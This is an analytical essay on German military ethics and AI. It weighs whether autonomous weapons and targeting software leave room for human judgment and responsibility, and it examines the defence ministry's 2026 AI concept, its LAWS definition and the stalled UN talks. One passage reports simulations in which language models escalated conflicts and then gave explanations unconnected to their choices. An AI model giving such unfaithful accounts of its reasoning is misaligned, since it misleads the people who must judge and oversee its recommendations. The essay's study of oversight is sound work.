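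It is also unclear how much a soldier has to understand. Wolfgang Koch discusses this with Ansgar Rieks, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy chief of the German air force, in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act* (Ethics and Armed Forces). Rieks points out that drivers use a satnav without knowing how it works. Koch compares AI to a hunting dog, which a hunter knows how to use through training and familiarity even though he cannot know exactly what goes on inside it.

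They are right that a soldier needn't know a weapon's inner workings, but he does need to know what it is likely to do here and now, and to whom. A driver finds out within minutes that the satnav is wrong, because the road doesn't match, whereas a crew may learn only after the strike, or never, that the software was wrong about a lorry. And if the hunter's dog bites a walker, the hunter answers for having let it off the lead, not for attacking the walker himself.

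### Responsibility that someone bore earlier

Wolfgang Koch argues in the interview that responsibility for an automated system always lies with whoever "uses, builds and designs it", never with the machine. His example is a frigate whose defences run fully automatically against missiles that fly just above the water. The commander has to switch this mode on, and would not do so in port during a sailing festival. Other people set the system's parameters beforehand, when they planned the mission, developed the program or did the research.

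This is convincing for the frigate. The commander knows what the system will shoot at, almost nothing harmless flies at that height and speed, and the danger will be over in minutes. He understands what he is activating and could leave it off.

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), Maciek Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, describes a similar case in which unmanned fighters attack enemy aircraft inside airspace closed to civilian traffic. He argues that the fighters would have no one to attack unlawfully, because only military aircraft are there and their crews cannot surrender at long range except by bailing out. Zając is concerned with legality, but his example also bears on responsibility, because a commander who closes the airspace and then releases the fighters has a good idea of what they will do.

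So at least some autonomous weapon systems leave the commander's responsibility intact, even though no human selects the individual target. Responsibility is harder to establish for the commander with the munitions over the road, because five hours pass between his decision and the attack, and civilians can use the road. How far he can answer for the attack depends on how much he could have known at four o'clock about the circumstances that matter at nine. That varies with the length of the mission, the size of the area, the kind of target and how quickly the scene changes. Högl and Jüngst ask whether humans must be able to intervene at the start, in the middle or just before the action. For weapons, they answer that humans must make the final decision. The frigate example suggests that a decision at the start is sometimes enough.

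Holding the designers responsible as well helps less than Koch implies. The engineer understands the software but knows nothing about the refugees, while the commander knows the road but has only a rough idea of how the software tells lorries apart. Between them they may have all the relevant knowledge, but neither understood this attack. Engineers are also mostly civilians, and nobody trains them as citizens in uniform or expects them to answer for an attack as a soldier would. Even if responsibility does move back to them, the doctrine doesn't cover them.

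The dispute is partly about how to define autonomy. Rieks defines it as 100 percent automation and says that anything less always involves a human decision. He adds that no army would want an autonomous weapon in this sense, because a commander gains nothing from a weapon he cannot influence. Grübel and Müller cite a similarly strict definition from the defence ministry, under which an autonomous system perceives, judges, acts and learns without human influence. They then struggle to classify the Switchblade, a loitering munition. As they describe it, humans set the area and the target in advance and can intervene during the flight, but the drone identifies the target and attacks by itself. The argument's claim about automation is true if only machines beyond all human influence count as autonomous, but it then rules out almost nothing that Germany might buy. If any weapon that selects its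 own targets counts as autonomous, the claim covers real weapons but is true of only some of them.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were discussing killings like those on the road well before the German essays appeared. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour in ways neither can foresee. Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust. Society could stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

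Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyers that this could happen, and the more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target and could not have foreseen it. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, so he considered using such weapons unethical.

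One reply is that the commander is responsible because he took the risk. He knew that the system sometimes mistakes a surrender for an attack and sent it anyway, so he answers for that decision, just as a gunner answers for firing shells that may fall short. Sparrow thought this reply weaker the more the weapon chooses its own targets. The commander is responsible for taking the risk, but not for killing those men. If the risk was reasonable, they were killed without anyone having done wrong.

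Some defenders of the technology accept this result. Rieks recalls air accidents in which a technical fault coincided with a human error and investigators could hardly trace the blame to a single point. Aviation solved the problem by making critical parts extremely reliable and insuring the rest. In a related philosophical argument, *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, holds that the fair distribution of a weapon's risks is crucial, not whether someone is responsible for each death. But airline passengers choose to fly, while the refugees on the road never agreed to the risk from loitering munitions. Insurance would compensate their families, but it would not meet the demand of Innere Führung's supporters that a Bundeswehr soldier judge the attack for himself.

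In his closing essay, Wolfgang Koch denies that the machine creates the gap. He says artificial intelligence becomes dangerous only through "natural stupidity", by which he means people's refusal to take personal responsibility. In his view, a machine is always an object that someone uses and never a subject. This view usefully corrects Högl and Jüngst, who would like military AI to serve as "citizens in Unicode", a pun that comes close to treating software as a fellow soldier. It also explains many real gaps, which arise because an organisation never settled who was in charge of what.

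Yet naming a responsible person in advance doesn't make it fair to blame that person. Rieks gives the example of an operator who is criticized for a bad result whether she followed the AI or overruled it. People ask either why someone so experienced trusted the AI or why she ignored such a good system. Rieks wants the software to display a confidence estimate, commanders to expect errors from it, and operators always to be able to override it. The confidence estimate helps the operator's understanding most, if it is accurate.

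The ability to override a machine helps only someone who has grounds for using it. Rieks mentions the pilot who landed on the Hudson River in 2009, a choice that the aircraft's computers would almost certainly have rejected. He also mentions the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which the aircraft's warning systems would have prevented if a controller had not intervened. Grübel and Müller see the same dilemma for a soldier who thinks the machine is wrong but knows that he makes mistakes too, and they want the Bundeswehr's ethics classes to prepare soldiers for it. Training may help a soldier stay calm, but he still needs information that lets him judge whether to overrule the machine.

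### The cost of giving up the technology

Another group of objections concerns the usually unstated premise that the Bundeswehr must not use force for which no soldier can answer. Critics reply that refusing a weapon is also a decision for which someone must answer. Wolfgang Koch says in the interview that people who want to act responsibly need superior technology, and that those who do without it give up the ability to act in an "ethically responsible way". Rieks says that without AI he would have fulfilled his responsibility completely but would lose every conflict.

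Supporters of human control share some of this worry. Bodemann and Popp call it grossly negligent for a superior not to engage with AI, because he owes his subordinates care and because less scrupulous powers will use it anyway. Grübel and Müller say that politicians have a moral duty to use AI to protect soldiers, and that even a long delay can be negligent. They also think AI could protect civilians. They suggest that with better technology, a German officer in Afghanistan might not have ordered the air strike on fuel tankers near Kunduz.

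The Kunduz example supports only part of what Koch and Rieks want. Technology that shows an officer who is standing around a tanker improves his understanding and leaves the decision with him. On the argument from responsibility, he can answer for his order better than before. Bock and Schmarsow defend AI on similar grounds in *Gedanken zum Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz beim militärischen Führen und Entscheiden*, saying that it lets humans decide faster and better. AI conflicts with the argument when its advantage depends on not waiting for a human. Koch says of drone swarms that "you have to let the AI off the leash", because rules around it might block the unexpected move that wins. Rieks would keep limits on the system. An army that followed Koch would gain most from the actions its commanders had not foreseen and could least answer for.

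In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell rejects the trade-off. She describes a view that security depends on having the latest weapons, and that legal or ethical norms that get in the way need reinterpreting. She contrasts this with the view that security depends first on robust respect for legal principles that rest on morality. The second view is a serious position for a country with Germany's history, but it may not satisfy a soldier facing an enemy who does not share it.

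Zając asks who has to prove what. He divides the burden of proof:

- Those who would permit autonomous weapon systems must show that they can comply with the law of war. For any particular design this requires rigorous tests, and he suspects that many designs will fail. Against the claim that no such weapon could ever comply, a single counterexample is enough, and he offers the closed airspace.
- Those who want a ban for other reasons must show that the reasons are weighty enough. Governments have a duty to defend their citizens, and countries such as Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea take a grave risk if they give up a decisive weapon. The reasons must rest on values that almost everyone accepts and apply to other weapons too.

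Zając finds that advocates of a ban have not met their burden of proof. He concedes that worries about nuclear stability and terrorism concern real harms but doubts that a universal ban is the remedy. He gives less credit to the arguments from arbitrariness, fairness and dignity. The blog Duck of Minerva, by contrast, leaves open whether the burden falls on governments to show that new weapons meet humanitarian standards or on civil society to show that they do not.

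Zając's list leaves out the argument from responsibility, which does fairly well on his tests. States already accept that someone should answer for unlawful killing in war. The principle also applies to other weapons. An anti-personnel mine kills someone whom no soldier selected, and most states have banned such mines, though mainly because they harm civilians. Zając could still ask what tangible harm the responsibility gap causes if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. Supporters can reply that people take more care when they must answer for the outcome. This empirical claim is plausible, but the German essays contain no evidence for it.

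Zając is also arguing against a universal ban, whereas a rule for the Bundeswehr would not bind Ukraine. Germany would be risking its own citizens' security and, as a member of an alliance, that of its neighbours. A government may take that risk if it gives a good reason. In *Beyond Deadlock*, Zając himself proposes regional bans or a promise of no first use as fallbacks if autonomous weapon systems prove unable to comply with the law of war.

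### The person killed

Advocates of human control often move from responsibility to human dignity in the same sentence, but these are separate arguments. The responsibility argument is about the soldier who uses the weapon, while the dignity argument, as Bernhard Koch makes it, is about the person it kills. Koch, who heads the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, begins *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics* (2024) by setting aside the idea that a machine inflicts an especially degrading death. People wounded by crude weapons often die slowly and in misery, so a precise machine that kills at once might be an improvement.

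He also accepts that machines may act on human bodies. He thinks most people would prefer a robot surgeon for an appendix operation if it had the better success rate. Killing differs because it is final and does not serve the person killed. Humans are conscious beings who know that they exist in a world with others. Koch argues that to respect that in someone, the one who kills must at least be aware of killing a human being. A system without consciousness cannot have this awareness, and for it killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. Haiden (2025) describes the dignity objection in similar terms in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*.

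Either argument can apply without the other. If a commander understood and intended everything that an autonomous weapon did, he could answer for all of it, but Bernhard Koch's objection would remain because the machine would still not know that it was killing a person. If an automatic gun shoots down a pilotless drone and the wreck hits a power station without killing anyone, dignity is not at stake, but someone must still answer for the power cut.

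Bernhard Koch concedes that his argument probably stands on shaky ground and rests on a moral intuition. If dignity belongs to a person's inner moral self, nothing that happens on a battlefield can damage it, but if battlefield facts can damage it, advocates of a ban have to explain why other weapons do not. The common complaint that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points also applies to systems that armies have used for years. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues more generally that advocates of a ban have struggled to agree on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity. Koch advises the campaign for a ban to give weight to other arguments, especially those about security risks.

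A further difficulty is that, in Wolfgang Koch's view, a weapon is only ever an object that someone uses. The commander is then the one who kills, and he is conscious and knows that people will die. Bernhard Koch would say that the wrong lies in choosing a technology that bypasses recognition of the victim. But a gunner who fires at map coordinates sees nobody either, and knows only in a general way that people are there. It is hard to say how much more awareness dignity requires. Zając thinks dignity requires nothing beyond obeying the law of war, since sparing enemy soldiers out of mercy may put others in danger.

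Sparrow's emphasis moved from responsibility towards respect. Nine years after *Killer Robots*, he published *Robots and respect* (2016), in which he looked for the source of the intuition against autonomous weapons in the foundations of the ethics of war. Bernhard Koch concludes that by handing decisions about killing to algorithms, we risk undermining our own moral foundations and acting without dignity ourselves. Some object that soldiers in ordinary wars hardly recognise their enemies as human either. Koch answers that this would make Innere Führung obsolete, because the doctrine depends on soldiers engaging with the idea of dignity.

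### What the doctrine adds

None of the argument's four steps mentions Germany, and armies that have never adopted Innere Führung reach similar conclusions. Grübel and Müller report that NATO's principles for military AI include human responsibility and accountability, and that the United States requires appropriate human judgment where Germans speak of human control. The Swiss army's journal, stratos, devoted a 2024 special issue, *Militärethische Perspektiven*, to leadership and training in the light of death and technology. A sceptic could reasonably say that the doctrine gives a German name to something most decent officers already believe.

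Despite this shared language, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP, 2021) found that allies' differing ideas of human control were an obstacle to operating together. At that time, Germany, France and Spain had not agreed on how independently their planned air combat system should act. Grübel and Müller warn against a special German path for this reason. Innere Führung causes no friction with allies if it requires no more than NATO's principles, but it then makes little difference. If it requires more, Germany has to persuade its partners or accept the friction.

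It does supply a reason for the usually unstated premise, and Högl and Jüngst find that reason in the founders' reaction to the Wehrmacht. On this view, an army whose soldiers carry out attacks they have not judged repeats a known failure, even if each attack is lawful. The comparison is limited, because soldiers of the Wehrmacht obeyed criminal superiors, and a targeting program is neither criminal nor a superior. But the habit of acting without judging could return even under a good government in Berlin.

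The doctrine also goes further than international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Dederer (2018), in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)*, reports that most lawyers do not expect that law to prohibit autonomous weapon systems as such, and look instead at the rules for using them, which concern whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attackers took precautions. An officer might approve forty strikes in an hour without looking at any of them. If the software's checks were reliable enough, every strike might be lawful, but the officer would still fall short of Innere Führung because he had not judged any of the strikes himself.

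The second difference is in what the army owes its soldiers. Humanitarian law protects soldiers when they are wounded or captured, but otherwise mostly gives them duties towards other people. Under Innere Führung, the army must also enable its soldiers to judge. For Högl and Jüngst this means teaching them how a system selects its information, and for Grübel and Müller it means preparing them to contradict a machine. A ministry would break this obligation, but not the law of war, if it bought a lawful weapon whose operators could not tell why it marked a target.

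The doctrine does not list forbidden weapons, set a minimum time for decisions or provide a penalty for the ministry. It also gives refugees on the road no protection beyond what humanitarian law already provides. They benefit only indirectly, if soldiers who understand their weapons and expect to answer for them set narrower limits on their use.

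## What German policy means by human control

Innere Führung does not list forbidden weapons or specify what German soldiers may leave to a machine. For a long time, other German sources offered little guidance either. The political scientist Frank Sauer complained that partner countries had published official documents on autonomy in weapons while Germany had nothing comparable. He thought this hurt Germany's standing with its allies, with worried citizens' groups and at the United Nations, and made it harder to test and buy weapons with autonomous functions.

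The gap has narrowed since the defence ministry (BMVg) issued its AI concept, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (K-9000/102), which took effect on 9 April 2026. The full text is classified. The BMVg released a public version in August that, by its own account, "largely" follows the classified one, so the rules soldiers work under may differ in places. Most of the public text deals with data, training courses, office software and committees, and only a few paragraphs concern the use of force.

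A head of department approved the concept, which is not a statute and mainly guides the people who plan, buy and test equipment. It does not seem to give soldiers orders, because its clauses on human control do not appear to carry the symbol the ministry uses to mark orders under section 2 of the Military Penal Code. A gunner who ignored those clauses would be disobeying an order only if a superior or a later regulation had turned them into orders. The EU's AI Act does not make human control a legal requirement either, because it exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

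### Control without interaction

The public version mentions Innere Führung only once, in Section 2.3, on ethics. The ministry writes that the use of AI must be consistent with the doctrine's values, norms and principles. The ministry doesn't explain which principle would rule out which use, and it tells readers to allow for shifts in norms during a crisis.

It then describes a "human-centred approach", in which humans keep control of critical decisions and AI supports them instead of deciding by itself. The ministry never defines a critical decision. A footnote extends the principle to software for personnel management, so choosing whom to promote presumably counts. It is less clear whether picking one missile out of four does. The Bundeswehr website refers to "important" decisions, which doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

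The ministry distinguishes *human interaction* from *human control*. Human interaction is something a person does in a particular engagement, such as confirming a target. Human control is broader and can exist without interaction. According to the ministry, humans interact with a weapon in selecting and attacking targets "whenever possible", but not every use of a weapon requires interaction. How much is needed depends on the operation. Less may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in urban areas.

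A commander who chooses an area of sea, a type of target and a time limit before releasing a weapon has therefore controlled it, even if nobody monitors it afterwards. Wolfgang Koch made much the same argument about the frigate, and it is now ministry policy.

This is hard to reconcile with the sentence about AI as a mere support, because when a weapon attacks without human interaction, no person has decided on that target. The two passages are consistent only if the critical decision is the one to release the weapon and everything afterwards is execution. The ministry may well mean this, but then a single human decision can cover any amount of killing, because releasing the weapon is one decision whether it operates for ten minutes or ten days.

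Earlier diplomatic texts used "interaction" and "control" differently from the German ministry, which gives "interaction" the narrow meaning and "control" the broad one. In their guiding principles on autonomous weapons, the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) used "human-machine interaction" as the broad term, covering various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Neither usage is wrong, but citizens who hear that humans keep control of a weapon will probably picture somebody who can stop it.

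### The nine Franco-German conditions

The BMVg concedes in section 3.3.5 that governments do not yet agree on how to put human control into practice. Germany and France want all members of the CCW to commit themselves to certain parameters. In the two countries' view, humans have sufficient judgment and control over weapon systems with autonomous AI functions if, "among other things", they meet nine conditions:

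1. They receive suitable training. This happens before an attack.
2. They understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it. They gain this knowledge beforehand, and during an attack it helps only if somebody is watching.
3. They can evaluate and observe the weapon's reliability. Evaluation belongs to trials. Observation could mean following the weapon during an attack or studying the results of earlier ones, and the ministry leaves this open.
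4. They set and validate the rules for its use. This happens before an attack.
5. They set a precise framework for each mission, including its aim, the types of target, the duration and the area. They do this beforehand. The limits still apply during the attack, but no human has to do anything.
6. They ensure that the weapon is reliable, safe and predictable by testing and certifying it. They also seem to have to protect it against unwanted access, though the German sentence is missing a word. Testing comes first, while protection has to last through the attack.
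7. They carry out a legal review under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. This usually happens long before an attack.
8. They bear responsibility for the decision to use the weapon, for its settings and for any violations of humanitarian law. They decide beforehand and answer afterwards.
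9. They use the weapon only within a responsible human chain of command. This applies throughout, but a chain of command exists even when nobody in it is looking.

Almost all the work that the nine conditions require comes before the attack. None of them requires a human to approve the target, watch the attack or be able to stop it, though the international panel that Grübel and Müller quote did ask for the means to intervene. Judged by the argument from responsibility, the conditions considerably improve the soldier's understanding, but the only alternative they guarantee is not to launch.

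In the fifth condition, the ministry asks for a precise framework, but not necessarily a small one. A commander who limits a weapon to ten minutes over an empty stretch of water has little left to watch or stop. But the commander who sent munitions to a stretch of road for six hours, against three types of military vehicle, also set a precise framework. The refugees would still have died even if he had met all nine of German policy's conditions for human control, as he could have.

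The ministry refers only to "humans", so different people can fulfil different conditions for human control. For example, an engineer may test the weapon, a lawyer review it, a staff officer set the area of operation and a sergeant launch it. An army can therefore comply with the policy even if no single person understands enough to answer for the attack.

The words "among other things" leave the list open, so Germany could add a duty to choose the smallest workable area, or to keep a means of breaking off the attack wherever one is technically feasible. Either duty would bring the list closer to what the German essayists on Innere Führung have in mind.

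### The ministry's definition of lethal autonomous weapons

The ministry complains in the concept that the public often wrongly equates AI in the Bundeswehr with lethal autonomous weapon systems, known by the English abbreviation LAWS. A footnote to that complaint contains the official definition, which the defence ministry agreed with the Foreign Office. To count, a weapon must meet three conditions at once:

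- Its main purpose is to use lethal force "solely against persons".
- It operates without any human influence or control.
- In that state it perceives its surroundings and its own condition, assesses the situation, decides, acts rationally, evaluates the result and learns from it.

Grübel and Müller had already struggled with a ministry definition that contained the second and third conditions. The restriction to weapons against persons narrows the definition further, excluding a ship's gun that shoots at missiles, a Patriot battery that shoots at aircraft, and the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts for radars. A drone that seeks out tanks will kill their crews, but its purpose is to destroy the tanks. Even a drone that could attack both infantry and lorries would seem to fall outside the definition, because of the word "solely".

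The second condition excludes nearly every remaining weapon, because a soldier who chooses where and when to launch a weapon has influenced it. Troops can use the Switchblade against people, but it does not count as a LAWS because humans set its area and target in advance.

An anti-personnel mine comes closer to the definition of a LAWS. It is meant to harm people and nobody influences it once it is in the ground, but it only reacts to pressure and neither assesses nor learns anything. The learning condition also excludes a modern targeting model that stops changing once it is installed. The BMVg wants this kind of model. Elsewhere in the concept, it separates the further development of AI systems, particularly machine learning, from their operation so that the systems do not end up in undefined states. Engineers may retrain a system with new data and even update it during a mission, but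 only after validating it again. A Bundeswehr weapon that taught itself in the field would break this rule whether or not it was aimed at people, so the ministry's technical requirements alone would rule out a LAWS.

Few weapons in service anywhere, if any, seem to meet all three conditions. Other definitions cover far more weapons. Metis' *KI in Streitkräften* (2024), a study from the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, describes autonomy as selecting and attacking targets without human interaction, which would include the ship's gun on automatic. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that there is no agreed international definition and that the American categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

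A government that wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) has a legitimate reason to define them narrowly, because a broad definition could accidentally ban the defences of its own frigates. It can still regulate other weapons without calling them LAWS. The narrow definition becomes a problem when a minister assures the public that Germany rejects lethal autonomous weapons, because the statement is true under that definition but rules out hardly anything the Bundeswehr might buy.

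### Paris, Washington and "meaningful" control

The ministry took its main formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", from the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty, and Germany reports in a submission to the United Nations that it endorsed it in February 2025. The ministry applies the formula to military force and ties it to a responsible chain of command. Because the standard is "context-appropriate", it allows less human interaction at sea than in a city.

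When the ministry first puts this phrase into German in section 3.3.5, it adds the adjective *sinnvoll*, "meaningful", but it leaves the adjective out at the end of the section. This may only be loose drafting, but campaigners for a treaty have long demanded "meaningful human control", by which they usually mean that a person understands a particular attack and can prevent it. The nine conditions do not require that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as rival terms for how much control humans have over a weapon.

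The American formula refers to human judgment rather than control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Like the German list, it also requires rigorous testing, training and doctrine. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article locates human judgment in the decision to authorise force before the weapon is deployed. It argues that talk of humans in or on the loop suggests a constant supervision that soldiers do not have even over many conventional weapons.

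The United States and Germany use different terms, but their positions are similar. In both countries, a human decision before launch can be enough, and the situation determines how much more is necessary. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes three different formulas among Australia's partners, all based on the same body of law. Germany differs from the United States mainly in wanting to ban one class of weapon, though there may be no weapons in that class.

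A smaller difference is in the verbs. The American directive requires designs to *allow* judgment, and a weapon can meet that requirement even if its operator exercises none. The German ministry says that it must *ensure* judgment and control. American law may move the same way. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment".

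### What the government told parliament

The federal government (Bundesregierung) set out its position in Bundestag paper 21/5169, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), eight days before the concept took effect. In the paper, the defence ministry answered eighteen questions from the opposition party AfD on the government's behalf.

German policy divides weapon systems into three classes: those with automated functions, those with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous ones beyond human control. The government rejects fully autonomous systems and seeks an international ban on them. It wants international rules for systems with autonomous functions under human control.

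The government's reply to parliament describes fully autonomous weapons more broadly than the concept defines LAWS, since it does not require that the weapon target persons or learn. A swarm that hunted vehicles, with no limits set on it and no way to recall it, would belong to the class the government rejects but would not be a LAWS. The broader description is better because such a swarm is alarming for its lack of limits, and there may be people in the vehicles. Both documents still depend on the meaning of "human control", which the reply does not explain.

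The AfD members also asked whether defences would become less effective against drone swarms too large for significant human control. The Bundesregierung replied that there was no such danger, and that the Bundeswehr always uses AI in accordance with the law, regulations and rules of engagement. This reply misses the point, because following rules does not make a crew fast enough to confirm two hundred targets in a minute. The Bundesregierung could have used the distinction between control and interaction to answer that a crew may let its guns engage drones over open water without confirming each one.

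The government's reply on software errors is even less substantive. The questioners asked who is responsible under international law if an autonomous system attacks civilians because of a bug or an AI "hallucination", whether the law is clear on this, and who would be liable. The government answered that lawyers could assess only a concrete case, and referred back to its answer on swarms. It could have said that under settled law a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whatever caused the error, even though individual guilt depends on the case.

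The concept is more definite. Its eighth condition makes humans responsible for violations of humanitarian law, and an annex on risks warns against letting responsibility diffuse, since the decision remains a human one even when a machine supports it. The ministry makes this less clear in a passage on documentation, which requires a named "person or system component" to be responsible for each decision. The phrase was probably meant for technical logs, where it helps to know which program produced an output. Still, supporters of Innere Führung deny that a component can be responsible for anything, and the words "or system component" should have been cut.

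The German government was asked whether common standards with the Americans and British might undermine Germany's rejection of fully autonomous attacks. It pointed to NATO's principles for responsible use, which require human responsibility, a weaker guarantee than a ban.

### Where the UN talks stand

Germany and France wanted an international text to include their conditions. The best opportunity was the seventh review conference of the CCW, which met in Geneva in November 2026. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

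A clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, the term "framework protocol" appeared, which nobody seemed able to explain. At around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

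The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The existing group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

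The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which was removed overnight, matched Germany's own position fairly closely. Germany wants to ban weapons beyond human control and regulate the others. The Bundeswehr has no new international obligation to implement, and the nine conditions remain a policy that a later government could rewrite without anyone else's consent.

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now work outside the CCW. That would be awkward for Germany because the ministry wants to add national rules to NATO and EU standards only where law or politics makes them unavoidable. A treaty without the United States would also divide NATO over AI weapons.

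### Three cases

**Ship defence against missiles.** A frigate's close-range gun set to automatic meets no part of the LAWS definition, since it shoots at objects rather than people, humans have switched it on, and it does not learn. Nobody interacts with it for each missile, which the concept permits at sea, but the crew knows what it will fire at and for how long. German policy accepts this use, as most people probably would.

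The ministry's reasoning is weaker than its answer. It treats the sea as far from civilians, but ferries and airliners cross the Baltic all day. The test should be how far away civilians are, whether or not the weapon is used at sea. The nine conditions may not apply to an older gun, which follows fixed rules, because they cover weapons with autonomous *AI* functions. Excluding such a gun does little harm because fixed rules are easier to predict, but other simple weapons can still be dangerous.

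A company sends a loitering munition over open farmland to look for armoured vehicles. After ten minutes the enemy jams its radio link. Depending on how the crew has set it, the munition either breaks off the search or continues and attacks whatever it recognises.

If the munition goes on after losing contact, it is still not a LAWS, because it seeks vehicles, humans have set its area, and it does not learn. The government must be rejecting weapons that humans have never limited, not weapons they have lost contact with, since otherwise it would also have to reject artillery shells, which nobody can recall in flight. Under German policy, the munition is under human control if the company met the nine conditions before launch.

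The clause on interaction "whenever possible" is harder to apply. Interaction is impossible once the radio is jammed, so on a loose reading the clause no longer requires anything. On a strict reading, the crew should have set the munition in advance to break off if it lost contact, which would have kept every attack subject to a human decision. Soldiers have a good argument for the loose reading, because under the strict one an enemy could disarm the weapon with a cheap jammer. The ministry does not choose between the two readings. It also does not place open country on its scale, which has air and sea at one end and cities at the other.

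A sensible rule would depend on what the company knew about the area for the rest of the flight. Five more minutes over fields at the front that farmers fled months ago are very different from five more hours over a road. The ministry requires a time limit but sets no maximum, so its policy allows both. Only the rules of engagement for the particular operation can distinguish between them.

A headquarters uses a decision support system to find enemy positions in a city where many people still live. The software ranks forty buildings, and an officer approves strikes one by one.

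The ministry expects the most human interaction in this case, and the officer provides it by approving each strike. The LAWS definition is irrelevant because the software is not a weapon. The nine conditions, as written, do not apply either, since they cover only weapon systems, and the ministry mentions only weapon systems with AI components when it promises an Article 36 review. The U.S. Department of Defense directive has a similar gap because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

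Under the general clauses that remain, humans keep control of critical decisions, and staff must be able to check whether the software's proposals are plausible. In the annex on risks, the BMVg adds that an AI system must not steer decisions through manipulative formats or suggestive wording. Germany has also endorsed REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), the closing text of an international summit on military AI in Spain. The text says decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The government told parliament that it takes this text into account in all relevant regulations.

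These are good principles, but they are much vaguer than the ministry's conditions for weapons, even though the software picks out buildings in a city and the weapons may be far from any civilian. The principles don't require the headquarters to limit the types of target, validate the criteria the software uses to rank buildings, or give the officer a minimum amount of time. A human approves each of the forty strikes, but nobody is required to have looked at the thousands of buildings the software left off the list, or to know why it put these forty on it.

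## Whether approving a machine's recommendation is a judgment

An officer who approves forty strikes in a city has, on paper, made forty decisions. The argument from responsibility also requires that she judged each target. *Judgment* here means weighing the reasons for and against an action in a particular case and acting on the result. An officer who judges a target would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

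Suppose the software marks a building as an ammunition store. The officer *judges* if she looks at the evidence for the ammunition, asks who else may be inside at that hour and considers whether the attack can wait. She *consents* if she approves because the software is usually right, much as a patient signs a surgeon's consent form. She *supervises* if she lets the software's target list go through and steps in when something looks odd, for instance when the list includes every bakery in town. She is then watching the system and may know nothing about this building. All three can end with the same button press, so an investigator can't tell from a log of button presses which one the officer did.

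Someone who approves a machine's recommendation isn't always being careless. She may have good reason to trust the software with one kind of target, as a frigate's captain does with missiles. But her judgment is then about the software, and it applies to a building only as far as the building resembles those on which the software has proved reliable.

Commanders have always approved targets that their staff prepared. Nobody expects a general to recheck every photograph, but the general can ask the analyst about the reasons for choosing a target. *Digital Escalation Potential*, an essay in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, argues that a machine differs from a person because its output has only causes, whereas people weigh reasons. The essay cites simulated wars in which language models escalated and then produced explanations with no logical connection to their choices. This is a good reason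 to distrust how a machine explains itself, but it doesn't rule out using the machine's advice, because a person can still judge how to respond to output that has only causes, as people do when they hear a smoke alarm and decide whether to leave the building.

The essay then proposes a "digital Innere Führung" that combines a soldier's veto with trust in the system. It accepts talk of ultimate human responsibility as long as soldiers keep the impression that they are wielding the weapon. This asks too little of soldiers, because the impression can be false, and a soldier who has a veto but no basis for deciding when to use it consents to the machine's recommendation without judging it.

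### What an operator needs in order to judge

The person approving a machine's recommendation needs time to judge it, and how much depends on the case. A few seconds may be enough when a fast object is closing on a ship, but not when the proposed target is an apartment block.

She also needs *independent information*, meaning something other than the software's own conclusion. If the software took the label "ammunition store" from a database and she checks it against the same database, she has only read the same claim twice. Raw video helps, as does a report from a patrol that passed the building yesterday.

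She must understand where the system's errors cluster, for instance that it confuses milk lorries with launchers or does badly in snow. This is more useful to her than an overall error rate.

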